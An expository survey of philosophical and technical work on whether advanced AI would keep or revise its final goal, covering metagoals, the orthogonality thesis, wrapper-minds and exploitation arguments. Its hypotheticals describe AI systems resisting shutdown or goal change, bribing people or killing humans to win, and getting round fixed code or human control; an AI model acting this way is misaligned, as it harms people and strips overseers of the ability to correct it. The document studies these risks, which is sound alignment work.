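The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone can fully solve the problem of keeping a goal fixed through open-ended self-modification. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he rejects protecting the goal by making part of the system unchangeable. He expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and a capable system could persuade or bribe people to alter the "unchangeable" code. Having other AIs watch over the system helps only if those AIs have suitable motives.

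He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals should change. A goal-stability metagoal steers the system towards a state where its top-level goals stay much the same through further rewrites. A metagoal for "moderated goal evolution" lets those goals keep changing, but only gradually.

The mathematics comes from fixed-point theorems. Let F be the process that turns the system's present pattern of behaviour into its next one, and let d measure the distance between two patterns. If there is a number c below 1 such that

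d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all patterns x and y, then repeated rewriting leads to a single pattern that F leaves unchanged. This is the contraction mapping theorem, and Goertzel uses a probabilistic version of it for goal stability. For moderated evolution he also uses versions of Schauder's theorem. The classical form of that theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without giving a method for finding it, so he relies on approximations that do. The fixed point in this case is a pattern in which the goals keep moving at a measured pace.

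A system that settles down in this way may still end up some distance from where it began. If c is 0.9 and the first rewrite moves the system by a distance of 1, later rewrites may move it by 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, adding up to a total of as much as 10. To keep the original goal, designers would need a small first step or a small c, as well as the guarantee that the changes die out. Moderated evolution has no such limit, because small changes can lead anywhere if they continue long enough.

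Each type of metagoal comes in three versions. In the simplest, the metagoal stays constant. In the second, the metagoal may also change gradually. In the most flexible, the measure of what counts as gradual may change gradually as well. Goertzel also suggests hybrids that let goals evolve when the system understands its situation well and hold them steady when it does not. He only sketches the proofs, and he recommends that developers try the metagoals in current systems.

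His simplest version moves the original problem up one level, since something must now keep the metagoal constant. An agent that cared about its metagoal for its own sake would have the usual reasons to protect it, and would face the same trouble with planning errors, successors and changing concepts. The most flexible version does not depend on a fixed metagoal, but it gives people less to rely on. If the measure of change can itself drift, a system may eventually make a rewrite that is small by its current measure but enormous by its original one.

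## Whether a superintelligent agent would question its final goal

An agent that protects its final goal judges every possible change by that same goal. Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would reason so narrowly. A person brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask whether sand is worth counting. If general intelligence includes the ability to ask such questions, a paperclip-making machine clever enough to take over the world may also be clever enough to see that making paperclips is not worthwhile.

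### Two premises and two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this doubt into an objection to what they regard as the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

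They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, where Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't make the argument valid, because the rest of the machine's intelligence might still affect which goals it can have.

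Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be harmless. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any human, threatens nobody because it deals only with the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that extra computing power and a secure electricity supply would help it win more often. Müller and Cannon answer that such a computer is reasoning about things beyond the chessboard, and they regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

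Müller and Cannon's example of the general is too weak for their argument, because she gives up only an instrumental goal. She still wants to win the war, and her skill at seeing the wider picture does not show that she would ever ask whether the war is worth winning. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the game is supposed to be fun. That adult may also have had the same final goal all along, such as the child's happiness.

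### A Go player that would rob a bank

To show what they find odd about the standard picture, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved AlphaGo whose goal is to win at Go. They list fourteen thoughts and sort them by whether people who warn of AI risk suppose that the machine could have them. These are some of the fourteen:

| Thoughts the machine supposedly can have | Thoughts it supposedly cannot have |
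|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing well |
| I cannot win if somebody turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| I would be more likely to win if I killed all humans | Stabbing people hurts them, so I should avoid it |
| More power over the world would help me | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

Müller and Cannon find the line between the columns arbitrary. If the machine can work out that banks and power stations are relevant to a game of Go, they see no reason why it would stop before considering whether winning matters.

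A superintelligent machine built to win at Go might not question that goal, because it chooses what to think about by what helps it win. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning by honest play and a 99 per cent chance if it bribes its opponent. Thinking about bribery therefore helps it win. Now suppose that considering with an open mind whether winning matters has a one-in-ten chance of persuading it to give up Go. This would cut its chance of winning from 90 to 81 per cent, so a machine that foresaw this would avoid the question, or would consider it only in a way that could not change its goal.

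This explains why the machine would not seek out such thoughts, but they could still occur to it. To plan the bribe, for instance, it has to predict whether its opponent would be ashamed to take the money, so it needs some idea of what people find honourable.

Müller and Cannon are right that the two columns depend on some of the same knowledge. A Go machine needs a self-model, which AIXI lacks, to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. With a self-model, it may well represent its goal too, but it could do that without ever judging the goal.

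### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon see four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep its final goal:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to, but would not do so.
- It would reflect on its goals, but never revise them.
- It would revise them, but not act on the revision.

They consider all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence would, since people are the only example anyone has studied.

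Häggström replied to each suggestion in 2021. He rejects the idea that the agent is unable to reflect, because a superintelligence by definition has every intellectual ability that people have. This argument holds for a superintelligence but not for every dangerous AI. The philosopher Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might overpower humanity if it were better than people in only a few strategically important fields. Such an AI might have no self-model, in which case it could not reflect on its goal.

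Häggström leaves open whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect on its final goal. It would certainly examine its instrumental goals, since finding good ones is a large part of intelligence. People also seem to benefit from stepping back to consider their lives as a whole, and they do this more than other animals. Häggström calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a more intelligent machine would do it even more, and he thinks the answer may depend on features that designers can choose freely.

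He thinks it most likely that the agent would reflect on its final goal but not revise it. He bases this on the usual argument for goal preservation and allows rare exceptions, such as an ultimatum from a stronger AI.

He rejects the suggestion that the agent would revise its goal but not act on the new one, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine announces that ecosystems matter more than paperclips but goes on making paperclips, it has not changed its goal. Müller and Cannon discuss a similar case, in which an AI has moral insight but lacks the motivation to act on it. They wonder whether an AI with no motivation would be dangerous at all. But a paperclip maximiser lacks only *moral* motivation, and is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

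The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that final goals last. Two machines might make paperclips in exactly the same way for ten years before one switched to preserving ecosystems. On Häggström's account, they had different final goals from the start, but an engineer could not use his account to tell in advance which one would switch.

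### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider all of them.

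Greater intelligence does not make every thought more strongly accessible. A cleverer agent is *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the moon isn't. Whether the Go machine would accept that killing all humans is bad therefore depends on whether this is true, which depends on what "bad" means:

- If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when everything else is equal, including the number of wins.
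- If it means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments" or "leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering", the machine may well accept the claim. But its choices depend only on Go, so it has no reason to act differently.

A machine that understands English would know that people who condemn killing are not talking about lost games of Go. It would probably accept most of the thoughts in the right-hand column as correct statements of human ethics. The disagreement with Müller and Cannon is then about whether accepting those statements would change what the machine does.

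Dung thinks a superintelligent agent usually would not question its final goal. He stresses that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, even though intelligence may bring skill at moral reasoning. A paperclip maximiser might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on their conclusions.

One objection is that people do change their final goals after reflection. Häggström, like Bostrom, suspects that they do so because they do not know clearly what they ultimately want. They try out one aim after another, and other people easily influence them. He compares the maximiser's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts also want to stop wanting the drug, and the maximiser has no such second-order desire, so an addict may be easier to persuade.

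Dung suggests that people's final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This preserves the comparison between people and machines, but it treats love of one's children or of justice as a means to satisfying such drives. His safer reply is that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in people.

### If there are moral truths

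Häggström concedes that most of this reasoning would fail if a certain view of ethics were correct. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's goals. Realism alone would not make a superintelligence good, since the machine might be unable to discover those truths or might not care about them. Häggström therefore lists three conditions, which together he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

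- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any such agent that knows what it is must act on it.

If all three hold, the paperclip maximiser will probably drop its goal once it understands enough. Häggström admits his answer to Lindenfors is then somewhat circular, because it assumes that making paperclips can be a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute. He doubts the Tall Order is true but does not rule it out.

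The third condition is a strong form of moral internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

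Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Internalists can accept that there could be amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who understands moral theory very well but feels no pull to follow it. They say that the professor does not *sincerely judge* that an action is wrong, because a sincere judgement would bring some motivation with it. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but denying that its declaration is a moral judgement would not prevent the killing.

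This exposes a tension within the Tall Order. The more motivation one builds into the idea of a moral judgement, the harder it is to show that intelligence alone would lead a machine to make one. A defender of the Tall Order would have to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent must acquire the motivation as well as the theory. Internalism cannot establish this if it is only a claim about what "moral judgement" means.

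Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis are also compatible. Someone can believe that the paperclip maximiser is objectively wrong and that it would not stop even if it knew this. Müller and Cannon suggest that one way to save the standard argument is to claim that no goal is better than any other, but they object that this would make it impossible even to discuss whether extinction is bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical of moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day.

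A superintelligence that followed the true morality might still be fatal to people. Müller and Cannon accept that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then convert all the matter it could reach into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would replace them. Bostrom proposed a compromise: give up almost all of the accessible universe, but keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

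### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) offers a route to moral behaviour that does not depend on moral truths. He starts with the difficulty of writing a goal in code. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it snaps at a touch, or if there is no paper left for it to hold. If only usable clips count, the machine has a reason to leave some paper and some people in existence. Programmers cannot settle all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

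Petersen describes a difficulty he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine compares possible readings of its goal with one another and with its beliefs, and looks for the set that fits together best. For example, it would reject a reading that both required and forbade paperclips under 20 nanometres. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

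Petersen accepts that coherence does not guarantee good behaviour. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. An agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves, or it will work against itself. He borrows the example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will cancel when the day comes, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Software can copy and divide itself, which blurs the line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that the machine will therefore see itself as part of a chain of agents with shared goals. The chain also includes its designers and, through them, other people. He thinks a machine that looks for a policy to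 fit everybody's goals together is plausibly reasoning ethically.

The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will affect how many paperclips exist. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, just as people who use contraception do not feel bound by what evolution selected them for. The machine would have a reason to use its designers' intentions to decide what "paperclip" ought to mean only if it already wanted to do what they intended.

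Petersen also acknowledges an exception. If a designer could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and people would still be in serious danger. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about the same chance of all being true.

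His argument is more convincing for a machine that is still working out its goal. Criticism could change what such a machine ends up wanting, because it does not yet have a settled goal that would give it a reason to dismiss the criticism.

### Moral learning and general competence

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that a machine may acquire moral sensitivity while it learns everything else. By this he means a reliable ability to detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness. He thinks this ability may have the same source as the ability to respond well to evidence. If so, designers could not easily remove one without damaging the other.

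Railton draws on the way children learn. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour, and they learn to predict people as part of learning to predict the world. Children of three or four will question a rule from an adult in authority if they think the rule is unfair or harmful. He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

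"Machiavellian" people are a harder case, because some are intelligent and successful over the long term. Railton replies that they exploit communities that other people sustain. In experiments where players can gain by trusting one another, strongly Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the "economically rational" strategy. No known community mostly behaves that way, and the most cooperative communities are the furthest from it. He compares self-driving cars that share what they learn about the roads with cars that each keep their data to themselves to gain an advantage.

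This is good evidence that cooperation makes groups more capable, but weaker evidence about final goals, since an agent can cooperate only as long as it needs its partners. A superintelligence might not need people for long. It could also build a community of its own copies, which would share data freely because they all wanted to make paperclips. The evidence about psychopaths comes from human brains, in which moral and other abilities develop together for reasons that may not apply to machines.

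Dung notes that Railton suggests superintelligent machines would tend to be moral by default, not that every possible one would be. Dung's main objection would still need an answer, because a machine's moral understanding may grow with its general competence while its motives stay the same.

### Setting one's own goals

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, prefers an older sense from Kant, in which an autonomous agent chooses its own goal. He argues that a general AI may well become autonomous in this stronger sense, because its goal is not separate from its understanding of the world.

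Totschnig argues that the meaning of a goal may change as the agent learns, as in de Blanc's ontological crisis. He thinks this threatens even goals stated in precise technical terms, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. He also claims that the agent's understanding determines whether it considers the goal *valid*. In his view, a general AI would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if it serves some value. It would then adopt only goals that its own values support. He expects this whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. He concludes that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but cannot hope to keep a superintelligence under control.

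Hume's dilemma is a serious problem for this argument. If the machine judges paperclips by some value it already has, then that value was its final goal and paperclips were instrumental. If it has no such value, it has nothing to judge by. Someone who believes in final goals will also deny that every goal needs a higher value behind it. The machine might agree that nothing justifies making paperclips and still make them, just as a person who believes that nothing justifies the wish to live will still jump out of the way of a car. This could happen if the process that picks the machine's actions does not take justification into account.

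In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis objects to the link between autonomy and changing goals. Dennis imagines a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until it judges that there are enough, then moves on to something more useful. Its highest goal never changes, yet most people would probably call it fully autonomous. A real machine might also change its highest goal without any insight into values, because its predictions are imperfect or it does not always choose the action with the highest expected value. Dennis thinks a machine might be both autonomous and friendly if people could give it its values instead of leaving it to discover them.

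### Whether an unquestioning maximiser is generally intelligent

Müller and Cannon could reply that a machine that never doubts its goal is not generally intelligent. Imagine two machines that are equally good at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that answer questions about ethics equally well. One sometimes gives up a final goal after thinking about it, and the other never does. Even if we called only the first one generally intelligent, the second would be just as hard to control, so the argument about existential risk would still apply to it.

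The reply that this merely redefines intelligence therefore succeeds, unless a machine that cannot doubt its goal must also be worse at something else. Müller and Cannon may have this in mind when they describe moving between narrower and wider frames as a single ability. If one learned mechanism let a machine both think beyond a chess game and question its own final goal, engineers might be unable to build the first skill without the second. That claim about how minds work needs evidence, which the example of the general and her battle does not provide.

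Definitions can mislead on the other side too. Häggström proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until somebody finds a kind that serves no goal, but any ability could serve some goal, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* also relies on a definition, drawing on a tradition in which ethics is part of autonomy. A machine that did not meet this definition could still refuse to be switched off.

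Formal models give some support to Häggström's side. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is a better example than AIXI, which cannot consider its own goal. The realistic agent shows that there is no contradiction in a perfect planner that knows its goal and never gives it up, but not that anyone could build one.

The comparison with humans also needs care, because a future AI might resemble neither humans nor today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist, observes that critics of the paperclip story accuse its authors of modelling future AI on today's machines. He thinks they want to model it on human general intelligence instead, and he asks whether that is a sensible aim.

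### Every possible design, or only the likely ones

These authors mostly agree that a superintelligence could understand a criticism of its final goal, but they disagree about whether the criticism would lead it to change that goal, and about how many designs their answers apply to.

| Author | Would the criticism move the agent? | Which designs does the answer cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | They see no good reason why not | Any general intelligence |
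| Häggström | Rarely, unless the Tall Order is true | Agents with a stable final goal |
| Petersen | Yes, while it is learning a complex goal | Perhaps not agents with simple goals |
| Railton | Probably, if moral and general learning develop together | Not every possible agent |
| Totschnig | Yes, if its values do not support the goal | Any general AI |
| Dung | Usually not | Some possible agents, and perhaps those trained by reinforcement learning |

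The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so Petersen and Railton could both be right about most machines without refuting it. Their arguments would still matter a great deal if people were unlikely to build machines that are exceptions. The mere possibility of a superintelligence that keeps its final goal is little evidence of how likely such a machine is.

Dung offers tentative evidence about likely designs from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible aim. Dung leaves open whether training on such arbitrary rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. He also treats the reward function as the system's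 goal, although the program that learned to hoard keys suggests that the two can differ. This weakens his evidence about which goal a system has, but collecting keys is no closer to a moral goal than collecting points.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it will probably end at the one true morality. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, or there might be none, so that the goal would never settle. If there are a moderate number, designers could not make just any goal last, but they could try to start a superintelligence close enough to a good resting place that its own reflection would take it there.

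## Whether trained systems would have one fixed goal

Häggström's picture of a path through the space of goals assumes that an agent has one goal at any given moment. But most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm makes a huge number of small changes to a neural network so that it scores better on some measure. Nobody writes a final goal into the network. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many writers on AI risk expect such a system to end up with a single fixed goal.

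### The assumptions behind the wrapper-mind

Nostalgebraist's wrapper-mind combines several assumptions that people usually make together:

- The agent has one final goal.
- The goal is fixed, so nothing that happens inside the agent ever changes it.
- The agent's outermost process optimises for that goal, or the agent at least behaves as if it did.
- That process decides which of the agent's other abilities to use, and when.
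- Control runs in one direction only. Nothing the agent learns while using those abilities can alter the goal.

A paperclip maximiser might play chess for prize money so that it can buy steel. Its chess routine chooses moves to win the game and has nothing to do with paperclips. The machine wins because of this routine, since the goal of maximising paperclips explains only why it entered the tournament and doesn't help it choose moves. The same goes for more general abilities, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what people think. If these abilities alone make a system effective, they might work just as well without a fixed goal in charge of them.

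A wrapper-mind's goal does not have to be consistent. The worry nostalgebraist raises is about goals that never change, so it applies to an agent whose preferences are inconsistent but fixed, and not to one whose consistent preferences change every year.

He cares about the difference because people could never argue a wrapper-mind out of its goal. His example is a child who loves spaceships at eight, studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and researches theoretical physics at thirty. Her adult interests grew out of her childhood ones as she learned more. A wrapper-mind would use all the thirty-year-old's abilities to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might understand how naive that idea was, but it would not want to improve it. A superintelligence without this structure might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are. Even so, nostalgebraist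 thinks that sharing the world with one could be bad for us.

### Why such a mind would arise

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for goal preservation explains why a wrapper-mind would remain one. But the argument applies to an agent that is already a wrapper-mind, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

Humans are nostalgebraist's main counterexample, because people's goals change over their lives and they often welcome the change. Writers on AI often cite the rise of humans over other apes as a model for how quickly machines might gain abilities, but there is little sign that humans outdid other apes by becoming more like wrapper-minds. The example shows that a mind can reach human ability without a fixed goal, but it is weaker evidence about minds far beyond ours.

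An observer could still claim that people have fixed goals. If a boy avoids girls at nine and seeks them out at fourteen, the observer could say that his utility function always included the way his tastes would develop. Like Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, this makes it true by definition that final goals last. It also removes the usual reason to expect agents to preserve their goals, because a boy whose goal already includes the change has no motive to prevent it.

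### Whether unstable goals settle down

Many people who expect trained systems to have one fixed goal agree that a system might start without one. Yudkowsky's account of how a paperclip maximiser could arise begins with a tangle of neural networks, some of which modify others, and the system settles into maximising something only at the end. On this view, goals become more stable over time because an agent that keeps pursuing the same goal has more influence over the future. An agent whose goal keeps changing would also prefer stability at every stage, though at each stage it would want to keep the goal it had then.

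Defenders of this view illustrate it with Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things. Once human-Alice has the means, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or brainwash her other self into sharing her aims. Or the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

Suppose human-Alice wants the lights on, werewolf-Alice wants them off, and each is in charge half the time. Getting her way for a whole month is worth 10 to either of them. Each gets 5 from her half of the month but loses 2 to the effort of undoing what the other did, leaving 3. If they became one agent that kept half the lights on all the time, each would get 5, so both might agree to do so.

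The story depends on conditions that a trained system might not meet. Alice needs a self-model to foresee that she will change, and she needs a way to bind her other self. She must also care about what happens while her other self is in charge. If human-Alice cared about the lights only while she was human, she would have little reason to chain up her other self.

Nostalgebraist doubts that stable optimisers are more effective in practice. An unchecked optimiser that pushes hard on one measure tends to find extreme results that score well on that measure and badly on nearly everything else, a problem associated with Goodhart's law. People who use optimisation therefore seldom put it in charge. An engineer may use gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, every day, but she also inspects the results, and if she finds that her test data were faulty, she collects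 better data and starts again. Similarly, a manager does not want employees to turn a project's aim into a formula and pursue it without checking back, and countries limit their rulers' power instead of looking for a perfect dictator.

He adds that an AI about as clever as a person would see this danger itself. Few people would turn themselves into perfect maximisers of a formula without a guarantee that it captured what they cared about. The AI would face the same choice, which is similar to the one Salib describes for self-improvement.

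An AI without a single fixed goal might agree to adopt one if it had every guarantee it wanted and plenty of time. It could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate optimiser to work on its behalf. Wrapper-minds (agents with one fixed goal) might then shape the future even if training never produced one directly. Gradient descent selects only for behaviour on the training tasks, so it may well find a single-minded optimiser that behaves well on those tasks and terribly elsewhere, a design that a careful engineer would have avoided.

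### Large effects and steady direction

Another reply to nostalgebraist is that an agent can have large effects on the world only if its actions work toward roughly the same outcome, because otherwise its later actions would undo its earlier ones. On this view, the larger an agent's effects, the closer its behaviour should be to that of an agent that maximises a utility function.

A simple calculation illustrates how much steadiness this takes. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps in a straight line ends up 100 metres away. If she picks a new direction at random before every step, she typically ends up about 10 metres away. If she does so only every 25 steps, the typical distance is about 50 metres. In general, the typical distance is about √(n·k) metres for n steps with a new direction every k steps.

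An agent therefore loses a lot by changing direction constantly, but much less by changing it occasionally. A person who spends ten years building a dam and the next ten developing a vaccine may have a large effect on the world with each. So the argument supports goals that last as long as a project does, which could be a week for some agents and centuries for others.

Those who make this argument do not claim to have proved that every stable agent is a maximiser. A satisficer, which stops searching once it finds a good enough result, might also leave itself unchanged. They also point out that a mind with shifting goals would still seek money, energy and its own survival, because these are useful for most goals, so unstable goals would not remove the dangers of instrumental convergence.

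### Values as a shifting distribution

Both replies treat an agent as having one goal at a time. Some researchers think a learning system's values are more like a probability distribution over many possible goals. The situation affects which goals guide the system's behaviour, and the distribution shifts as the system encounters new situations. Training strengthens whatever computations helped with the training tasks, so varied tasks should leave a system with many partial values.

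On this account, an agent's present values may give it a reason to adopt a new one. Suppose a person values honesty, kindness and not harming others, but these values may not help her much in choosing between two charities. Classical utilitarianism, on which the best act is the one that produces the most happiness, would make the charities easier to rank. But it also applies to questions her old values already covered, and might justify a theft that did enough good. She therefore looks for cases where the new principle conflicts with her old values. Each time, she can adjust the principle, restrict it to questions about charity, or reject it. She may end up with a refined version, such as rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that do the most good overall.

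Supporters of this account expect most systems that learn values to do something like moral philosophy, because all such systems will meet situations that their existing values do not cover. The process need not lead to values that people would like, since it starts from whatever values training produced. It could even lead back to something like a fixed goal. If a system compromised among its values well enough, it would settle on a policy that could not serve any one of them better without serving another worse. The system might then act as if it had a single utility function.

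The same researchers are more hopeful than most defenders of the wrapper-mind idea because an AI's distribution of values can partly overlap with the human one. An AI that shared many human values imperfectly might still produce a future with a lot of value. They expect such an AI to be morally uncertain by default, but are less confident that people could persuade an AI much cleverer than themselves.

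### The argument from exploitation

A more formal argument holds that capable systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because an agent that does not do so is open to exploitation. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out this argument and rejects it. Expected utility weights each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is:

EU(a) = Σ over s of Cr(s) · U(s, a)

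Here Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state s, and U(s, a) is how desirable it finds the result of action a in that state. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, a mathematical theorem guarantees that it behaves as if it maximised this sum:

- *Completeness:* it can compare any two options, either by preferring one or by being indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
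- *Continuity:* if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.
- *Independence:* if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

An agent with circular preferences breaks the second condition. Suppose it has an apple and will pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. It ends up with the same apple and three pence less. According to the argument, people will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so such an AI will not let others exploit it like this and must therefore satisfy the conditions.

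Bales finds a gap in the first step, because nobody has shown that breaking continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of a disaster might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. In both cases the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return, so the penny is not a guaranteed loss, even if paying it may seem foolish.

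He also doubts that competent systems would remove every inconsistency. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. An inconsistency harms an agent only if someone discovers it and can exploit it. Consistency would also not protect the agent from fraud, threats or a rival who understands the stock market better. Making its preferences consistent takes work that could go into improving its other abilities, and in a complicated world the calculations quickly become intractable.

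An AI with circular preferences might have a reason not to make its successor consistent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that doesn't prefer C to A might pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider worse than wasting the money.

Bales's last objection is that expected utility theory by itself rules out no behaviour. The agent that paid three pence for its own apple may have valued a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case its purchases made sense. The theory becomes informative only if we have independent reason to think an AI would have one sort of utility function rather than another.

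He does find a weaker version of the argument plausible. Pressure to be competent might push an AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where others are likely to exploit it. But we would then probably learn more from what we had found out about the AI's goals than from the theory.

### Consistent today, different tomorrow

The four conditions concern an agent's preferences at a particular time, so an agent can satisfy them at every moment even if its goal changes. For example, a machine could satisfy all four on Monday, when its goal is to make paperclips, and again on Tuesday, when its goal is to make staples.

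An exploiter could still take advantage of some changes in goals. Bales gives the example of a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Each government may be consistent, but together they behave like the agent with the fruit. An agent therefore has some reason to avoid goals that change in a cycle, but much less reason to avoid a single change, since nobody can keep charging it for returning to where it started.

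A fixed goal can also easily look like a changing one. Suppose one machine has always had the goal of making paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. Another machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but at midnight on Monday its goal changes to making staples. The two may produce exactly the same things, so an observer has to see how each treats its own future to tell them apart. If both can predict what they will do on Tuesday and have a limited stock of wire, the first will save some wire on Monday for Tuesday's staples. The second will turn all its wire into paperclips before midnight and, if it can, prevent the change to its goal.

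### Learning the goal from examples

A wrapper-mind that plans ahead needs a utility function that can score any future it considers. Such a function is hard to write even for a goal like making paperclips. If the function scores what the machine observes, the machine scores well only while it is looking at paperclips, so it may stare at the ones it has instead of making more. Adding a new camera could also distort the scores.

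The function could instead score the machine's internal picture of the world, which includes paperclips that are out of sight. But the designers would have to know in advance how a future superintelligence would represent a paperclip. The representation might also change as the machine learned, a problem de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Chess and Go avoid these difficulties because their rules fix both what a position is and what counts as a win.

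Some researchers conclude that the designers of any AI with complex goals will have to let it learn its utility function from examples. They would give it situations with scores, and it would adjust the parameters θ of a function u_θ(x), called a learned reward model, until the function fit the scores. Unlike AIXI's fixed standard for judging outcomes, a learned reward model can change with experience. Designers could correct a misunderstanding after deployment by supplying better examples, but the model could also drift or learn the wrong lesson from its examples.

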